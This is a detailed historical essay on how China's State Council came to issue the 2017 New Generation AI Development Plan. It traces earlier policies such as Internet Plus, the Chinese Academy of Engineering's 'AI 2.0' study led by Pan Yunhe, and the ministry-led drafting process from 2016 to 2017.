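# How China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan came about

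## The July 2017 plan and the policies it built on

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan sets out the Chinese central government's goals for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July as Guofa [2017] No. 35. "Guofa" is the label for documents that the State Council issues in its own name. In its cover notice to the Chinese text, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the State Council instructs every provincial government and central ministry to carry out the plan. The goal that drew the most attention abroad was the last one, which was for China to be the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030.

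The plan has three stages, each with output targets for the core AI industry and related industries. The wording and figures below follow DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with globally advanced levels | over RMB 150 billion | over RMB 1 trillion |
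| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over RMB 400 billion | over RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications; the world's primary AI innovation centre | over RMB 1 trillion | over RMB 10 trillion |

RMB 1 trillion was worth about US$150 billion at the time. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an early Oxford study of the plan, Ding (2018) calculated that the 2020 target for the core industry meant tenfold growth in three years. Ding based this on a market-research firm's estimate of the industry's size in 2017, but warned that the State Council may have used a different baseline. The line between "core" and "related" industries is also unclear. In some Chinese plans, the core seems to cover technology that any industry could use, while smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots count as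 related.

Five government bodies appear repeatedly in the plan's history. The premier heads the State Council, whose plans bind ministries and local governments. Of the ministries below it, the Ministry of Science and Technology is fairly small, but it controlled most central research funding in 2017 and led the work on the plan. The National Development and Reform Commission is the central economic planning ministry. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) stresses its broad discretion over spending, which lets it pay subsidies to technology firms quickly. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is in charge of industrial policy, including policy for factories, telecoms and electronics. The Chinese Academy of Engineering is a national body of elected senior engineers, known as academicians, who advise the government.

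The 2017 plan acknowledged earlier work. It cited state research projects in fields such as intelligent manufacturing and named one earlier AI policy, the three-year "Internet Plus" plan of 2016. Ding goes further, calling it a "myth" that Chinese AI planning began in July 2017, since crucial elements of the plan have their roots in older science and technology policies. Those policies support this claim well for the plan's industrial side but much less well for its research agenda.

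### Sensors, robots and factories

Accounts of the 2017 plan usually start in February 2006, when the State Council issued a medium- and long-term plan for science and technology that ran to 2020. According to *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017), a briefing for the Wilson Center in Washington, the 2006 plan put smart sensors, smart robots and virtual reality among the "frontier technologies" that China should develop first, and this laid the foundation for later AI research. That judgement is made with hindsight, because the briefing identifies technologies related to AI in the 2006 plan, but not AI as a field with its own goals.

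Manufacturing policy covered related technologies. In April 2012 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a five-year plan for smart manufacturing, in which computers monitor and control factory machines over a network. As He notes, the plan's key technologies included industrial robots and the networking of factory machines. On 8 May 2015 the State Council issued Made in China 2025 (Guofa [2015] No. 28), its plan for upgrading the country's factories, with the industry ministry in the lead. Its opening sections, as translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describe a manufacturing sector that is "large but not strong", dependent on foreign countries for key technologies and squeezed between developed economies and cheaper developing ones. The plan proposed smart manufacturing as part of the solution.

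AI was not one of the ten priority sectors that the State Council chose for Made in China 2025. Engineering360's *China Announces 10-year Plan for Manufacturing* (2015) lists the sectors, which include new information technology, robotics together with numerically controlled tools, aerospace, railway equipment and agricultural machinery. In February 2018, New America wrote that the programme "now has a major AI focus". Officials were by then using it to carry out AI policy, so its prominence in later accounts of Chinese AI is poor evidence of what the State Council had in mind in May 2015.

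### Internet Plus

AI got its own heading two months later, in the State Council's guiding opinions on "Internet Plus" (Guofa [2015] No. 40), which are dated 1 July 2015 and became public on 4 July. Premier Li Keqiang had introduced the phrase "Internet Plus" in the government work report that March. China Daily's *China unveils 'Internet Plus' action plan to fuel growth* (2015) summarised the idea as joining the internet to traditional industries to find a new source of growth. The National Development and Reform Commission led the drafting, which began in March and involved ten other ministries, according to USITO's *NDRC and MIIT Provide Detail for 'Internet Plus' Action Plan* (2015).

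The opinions consist mainly of eleven "actions". Ten apply the internet to particular areas: entrepreneurship, manufacturing, agriculture, energy, finance, public services, logistics, e-commerce, transport and environmental protection. The eleventh is AI, which is a technology rather than an area in which to apply one. The text in DigiChina's *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the "Internet Plus" Plan* (2015) sets three AI tasks. Agencies were to build up the AI industry, with large computing clusters for deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) and shared databases to train on; promote smart products for homes, cars and security; and make phones, wearable devices and robots more intelligent.

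The State Council already wanted companies and research teams that would lead AI development worldwide. But it set no numerical targets for this, and the AI action contains nothing on basic theory beyond a general call for breakthroughs in core technology. The State Council assigned the work to the National Development and Reform Commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. Under the document's rules, the agency listed first takes the lead, so the Commission, the economic planning agency, was in charge of AI policy in 2015. The State Council issued the document eight months before AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

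The State Council reused the Internet Plus formula in August 2025, when it issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through the economy and government, translated by CSET as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan traces its pattern of a technology "plus" a sector back to the 2015 Internet Plus policy.

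### The Internet Plus AI plan of May 2016

Two more specialised plans followed in the spring of 2016. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Finance issued the first, the Robotics Industry Development Plan for 2016 to 2020. According to Ding, its main target was an annual output of 100,000 industrial robots by 2020. Both He and Ding count it as one of two AI-focused plans that central agencies released before 2017. However, it is an AI plan only in that robots need some AI, and the science ministry was not one of the agencies that issued it.

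The second is more plausibly the direct predecessor of the 2017 plan. On 23 May 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission posted the "Internet Plus" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan on its website. It had drawn up the plan with the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, according to China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016). The State Council had assigned the AI action to the same four agencies ten months earlier.

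The continuity extends to the layout. In CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* the three main parts cover the emerging AI industry, smart products in key fields, and intelligent terminals. These are the three tasks of the 2015 opinions, in the same order and nearly the same words. The four agencies' own contribution was to break them down into nine projects:

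- **The AI industry:** research on core technologies and their industrial use; public platforms offering training data and computing power.
- **Smart products:** smart homes; intelligent vehicles; unmanned systems such as drones and uncrewed boats; smart security.
- **Terminals:** phones and similar devices; wearable devices; robots.

Seven of the nine projects are about products. The security project, for instance, covers image recognition and biometric identification, along with trials in residential communities and cities. The vehicle project ranges from adaptive cruise control and automatic parking to self-driving cars. Basic research appears in the first project, in which the agencies promised to promote work on the "basic theories" of AI through engineering laboratories and innovation centres, and to support research on computing modelled on the brain. The same project also covers chips,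 sensors, operating systems, machine translation and many other things.

The final part covers funding, standards, patents, training and foreign cooperation. The agencies promised to coordinate existing funding channels, including central budget funds and national research programmes, and to encourage private investment, but they created no dedicated AI fund. They also left out national defence, AI ethics and any plans for legislation, though they mentioned privacy and cybersecurity as subjects for technical standards.

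The plan's general aim for 2018 was for China's AI technology and industry to match the rest of the world overall and lead in some applications. It also set a target for market size, which differs between English versions. China Daily reported it in 2016 as more than 100 billion yuan, then about US$15 billion, while Ding wrote "hundreds of billions" of RMB and CSET's translators wrote "the 100-billion level".

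The Chinese text, *"互联网+"人工智能三年行动实施方案*, settles most of this with the phrase 千亿级的人工智能市场应用规模. 千亿 means 100 billion (a thousand times a hundred million), and 级 means "level" or "order". The target was therefore a market on the order of RMB 100 billion, and CSET's version is the closest. Ding's rendering isn't impossible, since RMB 300 billion would also be of that order, but it turns an order of magnitude into a plural that the Chinese does not contain. If the agencies had aimed at several hundred billion by 2018, the State Council's target of RMB 150 billion for 2020 would also look like a retreat.

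The two targets measure different things, so they don't form a single growth curve. The 2016 target refers to the market for AI applications, while the first column of figures in the 2017 plan refers to the output of the core industry. Ding's tenfold-growth calculation implies a core industry of only about RMB 15 billion in 2017. That is too small to plausibly reach RMB 100 billion a year later, so the 2016 target must cover a much wider range of business.

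### Sixth on a list of 69

The State Council itself issued the last precursor, the five-year plan for "strategic emerging industries", on 29 November 2016 and published it on 19 December. These industries were the high-technology sectors that it wanted to become pillars of the economy by 2020. According to the State Council's *China issues plan to develop strategic emerging industries* (2016), they made up about 8 per cent of gross domestic product in 2015, and the goal was 15 per cent.

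CSET's *13th National Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* gives AI its own section in the chapter on information technology, along with a short box announcing an "Artificial Intelligence Innovation Project". Its list of fields for AI trials, which runs from manufacturing and education through transport and healthcare to social governance, matches the list in the Internet Plus AI plan item for item. Research gets slightly more prominence, since the section's first task begins with basic theory and brain-inspired computing. The five-year plan still sets no output target for AI. The nearest figure is RMB 12 trillion for the whole information technology industry by 2020.

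An annex in the State Council's *国务院关于印发"十三五"国家战略性* divides the plan into 69 tasks and names the agencies responsible for each. The tasks follow the order of the plan's chapters. AI is sixth because its section comes after those on network infrastructure, the merging of broadcasting and telecoms networks, Internet Plus, big data and the core information technology industries. Ding presents the order as a ranking, with five "priorities" above AI, but the annex gives little support for this. If the numbers were ranks, merging broadcasting and telecoms networks, at number two, would have mattered far more to the State Council than new-energy vehicles, at number 21.

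The next column of the annex lists five agencies that share the AI task: the four from the Internet Plus AI plan and the Ministry of Finance. The annex names a lead agency for many other tasks but not for AI, although the National Development and Reform Commission again comes first in the list.

These policies had some central government funding. According to He, the 2017 central budget included RMB 1.05 billion for Internet Plus infrastructure and RMB 4.23 billion for key projects in emerging industries, and the 2016 budget included nearly RMB 2.8 billion for smart manufacturing. Each of these budget lines covers much more than AI, and He concluded that direct government funding for AI was difficult to quantify.

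### What was new in 2017

The Internet Plus AI plan is the natural comparison for the 2017 plan because it is the only earlier AI policy that the drafters mentioned by name.

| | Internet Plus AI plan, May 2016 | 2017 plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | Four central agencies | State Council |
| Time horizon | Three years, to 2018 | Thirteen years, with stages in 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
| Scope | Nine projects, mostly products and their uses | Research, industry, public services, social governance, national defence, law and ethics |
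| Basic research | Part of one project | Opens the list of main tasks |

The State Council outranks the four agencies that issued the 2016 plan, but the significance of this is easy to overstate, because the State Council had already included sections on AI in the Internet Plus opinions and the plan for emerging industries. The 2017 plan was its first in this series devoted entirely to AI. The difference in rank still matters in practice, because a State Council notice instructs every province and ministry, while four agencies of equal standing have to rely on coordination. The 2016 plan had left that coordination to an existing joint conference of ministries on Internet Plus.

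The near-term goal changed little. The four agencies had wanted China to be level with the world by 2018, while the State Council wanted it to be in step with "globally advanced levels" by 2020, a somewhat stricter standard with two more years to meet it. The goals for after 2020 were new, though the 2030 goal had a close model in the plan for emerging industries, which already envisaged China becoming an important world centre of manufacturing and innovation in those industries by 2030. The 2017 plan applied the same date and much the same wording to AI alone, and strengthened "important" to "primary".

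The plan also covered matters that the economic planners had not touched. The State Council wanted AI to strengthen national defence and help maintain social stability. It listed risks, including lost jobs, violations of privacy and problems for international relations. It called for the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, and the beginnings of a body of AI law by 2025. Little of this came from Internet Plus, which was a policy for finding new business.

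The largest break is in research. The drafters of the 2017 plan admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, even though it ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents. They put a programme of basic theory at the head of the main tasks, and built it around fields such as these:

- big data intelligence, which turns large amounts of data into knowledge and decisions;
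- cross-media intelligence, which combines text, images, sound and other kinds of information;
- swarm intelligence, which pools the efforts of many participants over a network;
- hybrid enhanced intelligence, which joins human and machine abilities;
- autonomous intelligent systems.

Hardly any of this vocabulary occurs in the Internet Plus AI plan or in the AI section of the plan for emerging industries. Those texts cover deep learning, computer vision, speech and brain-inspired computing, mostly with products in view. The agency in charge had also changed. New America's list of AI policies gives the National Development and Reform Commission as issuer of the 2016 plan and the Ministry of Science and Technology as lead agency for the 2017 one, and a ministry that pays for research had good reason to put research first. One item in Ding's table of precursors, "AI 2.0", did not start out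 as an industrial policy. It was a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and in February 2017 the government added it to its megaprojects, the largest of its centrally funded research programmes.

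## The Chinese Academy of Engineering's proposal for "AI 2.0"

"AI 2.0" is Pan Yunhe's name for a new stage of AI built on big data, networks and cooperation between people and machines. Pan is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and a former executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He led the Academy's study of the idea, and much of the research agenda in the 2017 plan comes from that study.

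### When the study began

According to Wu Fei (2019), in the slides *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展*, the Academy was already planning its AI 2.0 project when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, the event to which many accounts trace the 2017 plan. Wu is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University who has written papers with Pan. In July 2015, Wu writes, Pan discussed AI 2.0 with Xu Kuangdi, a former president of the Academy, and Zhou Ji, its president at the time. On 21 December 2015 the Academy approved a major consulting project on a development strategy for "China's AI 2.0", with Pan in charge. The project held its launch meeting in Beijing on 22 March 2016, a week after the Go match ended.

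The evidence for the July 2015 conversation is fairly weak. It was private, and Wu reported it three and a half years later, when early origins for the plan reflected well on everyone involved. The December approval is stronger evidence because it was a formal decision by a national body on a known date. Going by that date alone, the study began about eleven weeks before the match.

The study predates the match, but the decision to ask the government for a national programme came after it. Wu writes that the project team made this decision at the launch meeting, after unnamed leaders had advised that AI research should "lay eggs along the way", meaning that it should produce usable results before reaching its final goals. Wu gives this advice as the reason for the decision and does not mention Go in explaining it.

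By the launch meeting, the study also had seven groups. Five worked on big-data AI, crowd intelligence, cross-media reasoning, human-machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous unmanned systems. A sixth worked on applications and a seventh on combining the results. Pan headed the big-data group. The heads of the other four research groups came from Beihang, Peking, Xi'an Jiaotong and Tsinghua universities, and the head of the applications group came from the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned maker of missiles and spacecraft.

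### The academicians' proposal

By Wu's account, the team proposed in mid-May 2016 that China launch a major science and technology programme called "China AI 2.0". The economic planners posted their own Internet Plus AI plan on 23 May, so two AI initiatives were moving through the central government at almost the same time. The planners' initiative was mostly about products, while the team's was about research. On 17 July the team met in Shanghai to hear the central leadership's favourable response.

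The official account gives a later date. When presenting the finished plan to the press on 21 July 2017, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, said that Xu Kuangdi and other academicians had proposed a major national AI programme in July 2016, and that the leadership had quickly accepted the idea (State Council Information Office, 2017). The title Li quotes is almost the same as Wu's, so both are very probably describing one document. Li most likely dated the proposal from the leadership's response, which would explain the two-month gap. Wu's chronology is more detailed and separates the submission from the response, so mid-May is the better date for the submission.

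Li named Xu rather than Pan. Xu, an engineer, had also been mayor of Shanghai, which gave him political standing outside the Academy.

### Pan's argument

Pan set out the reasoning for foreign readers in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), published at the end of December 2016 in the Academy's English-language journal, *Engineering*. The leadership had already accepted the proposal by then, so Pan was publicising an existing idea.

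The argument starts from a claim about what makes AI advance. One force is research. The other is the "information environment", meaning the networks, devices and data of the time, together with what society wants from AI. Pan holds that the second force is always the stronger one, and supports this with three setbacks:

- In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that progress in AI was disappointing, above all in robotics, and that robot research should stop. Pan replies that AI was still in its infancy.
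- In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began to build a "fifth-generation computer" that would reason with stored knowledge, using about 1,000 processors working in parallel. The project had spent US$850 million by 1992 without solving the key technical problems. Pan concludes that software and new ideas should lead, with hardware in support.
- In 1984 work began on Cyc, an attempt to enter all of human common sense into a computer by hand. Search engines and the web overtook it in the 1990s, and Pan's lesson is that machines have to gather knowledge from their surroundings automatically. (Pan places Cyc at Stanford University. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had in fact left Stanford to build it at a research consortium in Texas.)

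Pan concludes that all three failed because AI did not fit its information environment. This explanation fits Cyc well, because the web made hand-entered knowledge look slow and expensive. It fits the Japanese case less well and the British case hardly at all, since Pan attributes the British failure to the field being young. One close fit among three cases is thin support for a general law about what drives AI.

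Pan then argues that the environment has changed in four respects. Phones, sensors and wearable devices have spread, so that a digital world now exists alongside the physical world and human society. Demand for AI increasingly comes from outside universities, from hospitals, factories and city governments. The field now aims less to imitate a human mind and more to build systems that combine people, machines and networks. There is also far more data, in many more forms. Because he considers the environment the stronger force, he concludes that these changes must be bringing AI into a new stage, which he calls AI 2.0.

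The argument is attractive to a Chinese government because it implies that a country behind in basic theory can still lead in what supposedly matters more. Pan points to more than 330 Chinese cities with "intelligent city" projects, and to industrial robot sales, which rose 54 per cent to 56,000 in 2014. The 2017 plan makes a similar argument. In DigiChina's translation, it includes "massive data resources" and "huge demand for applications" in China's "unique advantage" in AI.

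### The five directions

Pan proposed that China focus on five kinds of research. These match the five research groups in the Academy's study and appear again in the 2017 plan's programme of basic theory.

One of Pan's examples of **big-data intelligence** is the Google DeepMind software that managed the cooling fans, windows and other equipment of a Google data centre. It controlled 120 variables and, according to Pan, improved power efficiency by 15 per cent.

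EyeWire, a game from Princeton University, is an example of **internet crowd intelligence**. In it, 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries coloured in images of nerve cells from the retina, which helped researchers map how the cells connect.

Under **cross-media intelligence**, Pan cites programs that write descriptions of what happens in a video.

**Human-machine hybrid intelligence** includes powered exoskeletons and surgery that a surgeon and a machine perform together.

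**Autonomous intelligent systems** are machines that act by themselves and need not resemble people or animals. Pan contrasted the American military's four-legged "mechanical mule", which did not get beyond trials, with the rapid progress of drones and driverless vehicles. He thought that understanding this was especially important for Chinese manufacturing.

This idea of AI is broad, and parts of it stretch the term. Pan's other examples of crowd intelligence include Wikipedia and question-and-answer websites, where people do nearly all the thinking. Deep learning, which was behind most of the field's recent successes, appears mainly as one technique within big-data intelligence. Pan calls it very important but objects that deep models are hard to explain and do not generalise well. He wants to combine learning from data with explicit knowledge. Zhuang, Wu, Chen and Pan (2017) develop this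 proposal in *Challenges and opportunities* and expect the combination to lead to more robust and more general AI.

In 2016, Pan thought that machines might surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years. Ten years later, general-purpose models built on deep learning write software, prove new theorems and work for long stretches as agents, and 60 years looks far too long. Li Meng was already less cautious in July 2017, when he told reporters that experts abroad generally expected AI close to the human level around 2050, but he placed this "strong AI" in a later stage than the one the plan was about. Neither Pan nor the ministry was presenting the programme as a race to build a machine with general human intelligence.

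### Pan's paper beside the plan

The 2017 plan opens with a description of the "strategic situation", and its first paragraph lists five technologies that have become the focus of AI development. The table sets this list, from the Chinese text of *新一代人工智能发展规划*, beside Pan's five directions. The middle column gives the change in AI research that Pan associates with each direction near the end of the paper.

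| Pan's direction | The change Pan describes | The plan's wording | Literal translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big-data intelligence | Learning that combines data with knowledge | 大数据驱动知识学习 | Knowledge learning driven by big data |
| Cross-media intelligence | From handling images, sound and text separately to learning across them | 跨媒体协同处理 | Collaborative cross-media processing |
| Human-machine hybrid intelligence | From intelligent machines to collaboration between people and machines | 人机协同增强智能 | Intelligence augmented by human-machine collaboration |
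| Internet crowd intelligence | From individual intelligence to that of networked groups | 群体集成智能 | Integrated group intelligence |
| Autonomous intelligent systems | From robots to autonomous machinery and products in general | 自主智能系统 | Autonomous intelligent systems |

Both lists contain the same five items. The order also matches Pan's closing account of the changes, though Pan's section headings put crowd intelligence second. English readers can miss one of the matches because DigiChina's translators write "swarm" where Pan writes "crowd" for the Chinese 群体 ("group").

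This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the division is unusual. The term "cross-media" is particularly telling because Pan says that Chinese scientists proposed the concept of cross-media computing, citing a 2008 article that he co-wrote.

The passage leading up to the list is also similar. The drafters write that after 60 years of development, AI has "entered a new stage" because mobile internet, big data and sensor networks have combined with strong social and economic demand. This condenses Pan's argument and leaves out the three setbacks. The drafters added supercomputing and brain science to the driving forces, and after the five technologies they mentioned brain-inspired intelligence and the trend towards specialised chips. Brain-inspired computing had featured in both of the 2016 plans that covered AI research, and brain science already had its own megaproject.

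It is more likely that the paper and the plan both came from the same study than that the drafters worked from the paper. The Academy's groups had presented research plans under much the same headings in March 2016. A notice from that autumn, Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), repeats the headings in its report of a planning meeting at the Academy on 1 September.

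At Li Meng's press briefing, a reporter from state television asked what was "new" about new-generation AI. Li listed the same five changes as Pan, in the same order. Li also said that the new AI could read, manage and reorganise human knowledge and offer suggestions on social problems. Pan had written the same about AI 2.0 seven months earlier, in nearly the same words.

### The sixteenth megaproject and the change of name

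The academicians had asked for a research programme, and the government gave them one by adding AI to its list of megaprojects, which had not originally included it. On 22 July 2016, five days after Pan's team heard the leadership's response, Li Meng briefed reporters on 15 megaprojects that were to run to 2030. In the transcript from the State Council Information Office (2016), Li and a colleague describe projects on quantum communication, cybersecurity, brain science, big data, and smart manufacturing and robots. They mention AI only in passing, as one of several strategic technologies.

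Ding dates its addition as the sixteenth project to February 2017, seven months after the first 15. But *Major science innovation projects set for this year* (Zhang, 2017) reports that Wan Gang, the science minister, said at a press conference on 11 March 2017 that China would launch "all 15" projects that year. Wan may have been using the published number while a decision on AI was still internal. Li confirmed in July 2017 that there were now 16 projects and that the new one was for AI, but gave no date for the decision. Ding's February date is therefore plausible, but the addition can be dated firmly only to between July 2016 and July 2017.

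By the time of Li's announcement, the project had a new name. The Academy's study and the proposal of May 2016 had both used "AI 2.0". In December Pan offered a preliminary definition of AI 2.0 as "the new generation of AI". A month later Zhuang and colleagues treated the two terms as equivalent, although their Chinese abstract has 下一代 ("next generation") where the plan has 新一代 ("new generation"). In July 2017 the State Council put "new generation" in the plan's title. Li used it for the megaproject and left out "2.0" when quoting the title of the academicians' proposal.

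If Ding is right that the project joined the list as AI 2.0, its official name therefore changed sometime in the first half of 2017. The new name did not change the project's content. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), the call for applications for the megaproject's first RMB 870 million, still organised the work around the same five directions.

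## Drafting the plan, July 2016 to July 2017

In July 2016, the central leadership accepted the academicians' proposal for a research programme and ordered a national development plan for AI. At the press briefing of 21 July 2017, Vice-minister Li Meng described how officials then wrote the plan.

### Li Meng's account

The Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted the plan with help from other agencies, according to the State Council Information Office's transcript. Vice-Premier Liu Yandong, who was responsible for science and technology, directly supervised the work. Li Meng said that the Academy's earlier studies had laid a very good foundation and that the drafters had sought opinions widely. They looked at other countries' AI plans and at the strategies of large foreign technology companies. The main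 lesson they drew from the companies was to compete for talent.

Several hundred experts took part, including academicians, university researchers and AI specialists from companies. Li Meng was counting everyone who had worked on either the research or the drafting, so the number who wrote the text was surely much smaller.

The Politburo Standing Committee (the small group at the top of the Communist Party) and the State Council's executive meeting then approved the plan. Li Meng gave no date for either approval, but both presumably came by 8 July, the date on the State Council's notice.

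Li Meng was well placed to know all this, but also spoke for a ministry that had good reason to make the process look orderly. Li described no disagreements, gave almost no dates between July 2016 and July 2017, and named nobody who did the drafting.

Li Meng said that Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, had issued several written instructions on AI. These instructions, called 批示, are comments that a leader writes on a document and sends back to officials to act on. By his summary, Xi wrote that AI would profoundly change human social life and change the world, and told officials to seize the opportunity, get ahead in the field and speed up their work. The plan's opening sentence in Chinese contains the same phrase, 将深刻改变人类社会生活、改变世界, and the next sentence is about opportunity and "first-mover advantage". The drafters most likely built their opening around Xi's words, which would mean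 that he sent at least one of the instructions before they finished. Li Meng gave no dates for the instructions, so it is unclear from them whether Xi's interest in AI came before or after the academicians' proposal.

A reporter from Phoenix Television asked what the plan would mean for America's dominance in AI. Li Meng replied that China had not issued it to challenge any country, and *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), from the state news agency Xinhua, repeated this for foreign readers. The reply is in tension with the plan's first section, where the drafters call AI "a new focus of international competition" and urge China to seize the initiative.

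### From March to July 2017

The public first heard of the plan in March 2017, during the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's parliament. On 5 March Premier Li Keqiang delivered the *Report on the Work of the Government* (2017), which sets out the government's priorities each year. It included AI for the first time. According to Li Meng's summary, the premier wanted faster development and commercial use of AI and other technologies, and bigger and stronger industrial clusters. These were industrial policy goals, and they gave little hint of the research programme to come.

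Six days later Wan Gang, the science minister, told reporters that he expected to release his ministry's plan soon after the session closed on 15 March, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017). Wan also promised a special fund for fundamental research and core AI technologies but did not give its size.

The finished plan contains no such fund. Its section on resources describes drawing on existing public money and attracting private capital. Wan may have been referring to the AI megaproject, which had almost exactly the purpose he described. If so, he was hinting at a sixteenth megaproject on the same day he publicly counted 15, and the decision to add it was probably well advanced by then.

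Business leaders were lobbying for a plan in the same weeks. On 6 March Lei Jun, the founder of the smartphone maker Xiaomi and a deputy to the Congress, called for "top-down structures and special planning" on AI, as Liu (2017) reported in *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI*. The founders of Baidu, the search company, and Geely, the carmaker, also wanted the government to take the lead. These appeals came about eight months after the leadership had ordered the plan, so they cannot have caused it. They could still have affected its contents, though the drafters were already consulting company specialists among their experts.

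Although the plan was due "soon after" the session, it took four months. Li Meng did not explain the delay. Consultation between agencies or the wait for the Standing Committee's approval could account for it.

On 29 June Wan announced at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin that the plan was ready. Two newspapers reported the next step differently. *China intending to take lead with national AI plan* (Ma and Zhang, 2017), in China Daily, said the government would soon release the plan "for public review". The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to set out artificial intelligence development plan up to 2030* said officials would soon release it "to the public" and didn't mention a review.

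There was almost certainly no public review. The State Council completed the plan on 8 July, nine days after the speech. In that time officials would have had to publish a draft, collect comments, revise the text and clear the final version with the leadership. The document they published on 20 July was final and came with instructions to carry it out. Li Meng's remark about seeking opinions widely concerns the drafting stage, and the briefing transcript contains nothing about a public comment period. "Public review" is probably a loose translation of a phrase that meant only publication.

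### Why the science ministry led

Li Meng listed the Ministry of Science and Technology first among the three drafting bodies but did not call it the leader. New America does call it the leader, and the government's presentation of the plan supports this. The three officials at the briefing, Li Meng and the heads of the departments for innovation policy and high technology, all came from the ministry, and nobody from the National Development and Reform Commission or the Academy spoke. The same day, Wang Zhigang, the ministry's party secretary, explained the plan in an interview with Xinhua and set out what the ministry would do next, starting with the megaproject.

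New America attributes the Ministry of Science and Technology's role to its record in research. The ministry had run the 863 Program for applied research and the 973 Program for basic research, named for their founding dates of March 1986 and March 1997. Both had supported technologies that underlie AI. By 2017 a single National Key R&D Programme had replaced them. The ministry's progress report on that programme, *国家重点研发计划2017年度实施情况*, records 50 special projects under way at the end of 2017. The 15 in high technology include intelligent robots, high-performance computing, and cloud computing with big data. None of the 15 is for AI as a whole, an obvious gap for a ministry already funding much of the surrounding research.

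The ministry's hold on central research funding was another reason. (New America also counts the National Natural Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, among the ministry's subordinate bodies. In fact the foundation came under the ministry only in the government reorganisation of March 2018.)

The academicians' route to the leadership probably mattered more than either of these. They had proposed a major science and technology programme, and the ministry handled such programmes, as Li Meng's briefing on the first 15 megaprojects had shown. Liu Yandong's role probably also favoured the ministry. New America describes her as having little background in technology and relying on the science agencies for detailed policy. This explanation is an inference, since no official has said publicly why the ministry got the job, but it is simpler than a contest in which the ministry took AI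 away from the economic planners.

The National Development and Reform Commission helped to draft the plan while continuing with AI projects of its own. In March 2017 Robin Li, Baidu's founder, said that the Commission had asked his company to lead a national engineering laboratory for deep learning. Huanqiu (2017) reported that he saw this as a response to "China Brain", a national AI project he had proposed earlier. That October the Commission published requirements for its own AI funding scheme and announced an industry alliance of more than 200 companies. In December the industry ministry followed with a three-year action plan for the AI industry.

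### A ministry's bid for relevance, or a planners' compromise?

Within two weeks of the plan's release, Western analysts offered two explanations of it in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a set of short essays by the plan's translators.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought that the plan was "clearly driven" by a "waning" science ministry and the research bureaucracy around it, and that these officials were using the rise of AI to stay relevant. They pointed out that the drafters had tied AI to almost every other significant state research programme and placed a new office inside the ministry.

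Rogier Creemers put more weight on the habits of central planning. Chinese planners, he argued, start from one fundamental problem of the age, which at that time was the gap between people's material needs and the country's productivity. They derive smaller problems from it, layer by layer, and try to solve them all. The AI plan is a product of this method, so it has a long list of aims and little on how to reach them. Creemers also thought that officials had included some passages purely "to soothe ruffled feathers" in a bureaucracy that needs consensus. He still took the plan seriously, because officials had used real political capital to draft it and he expected considerable resources to follow.

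The plan's last part, in DigiChina's translation, is a good place to test these readings, because there the drafters set out who would coordinate the work:

- A "leading small group" on reform of the science and technology system has overall charge. Groups of this kind bring senior officials together to settle questions that cut across ministries.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology, with "relevant departments", runs the AI megaproject. An existing joint conference of ministries on research programmes supports it.
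- A new office within the same ministry is responsible for moving the whole plan forward.
- A new committee of advisers studies long-term questions and assesses major policy decisions.

The drafters named only one ministry here, the Ministry of Science and Technology. The National Development and Reform Commission, which had come first among the five agencies sharing the AI task in November 2016, has no named role. Triolo and Webster are also right about the links to other programmes. The drafters called the arrangement "1 + N", meaning one AI megaproject with many existing research programmes around it, on chips, supercomputers, brain science, quantum computing, robots and other subjects. On paper, at least, this put the ministry's new project at the centre of much state research.

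The ministry gained from the plan, but that does not show that it set the plan in motion for that reason. Li Meng and Wu Fei both say that the initiative came from the Academy and that the leadership then decided to have a plan. Triolo and Webster also give no evidence that the ministry was in decline. In a February 2018 essay for New America, Triolo and his co-author instead wrote that it had "asserted itself" in AI. The ministry also did not gain command over other agencies. Major decisions stayed with the leading small group, and the new office, which was housed in the ministry, had to coordinate agencies of the ministry's own rank.

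Creemers's explanation better fits the form of the text, in which the drafters fitted AI into a larger scheme. At the briefing, a Xinhua reporter asked how the plan's three stages related to the national innovation strategy. Xu Jing, head of the ministry's innovation policy department, answered that the goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 were highly consistent with that strategy's steps towards making China a scientific power. Asked about another passage, Li Meng called the document a national plan that had brought together a consensus of all parties.

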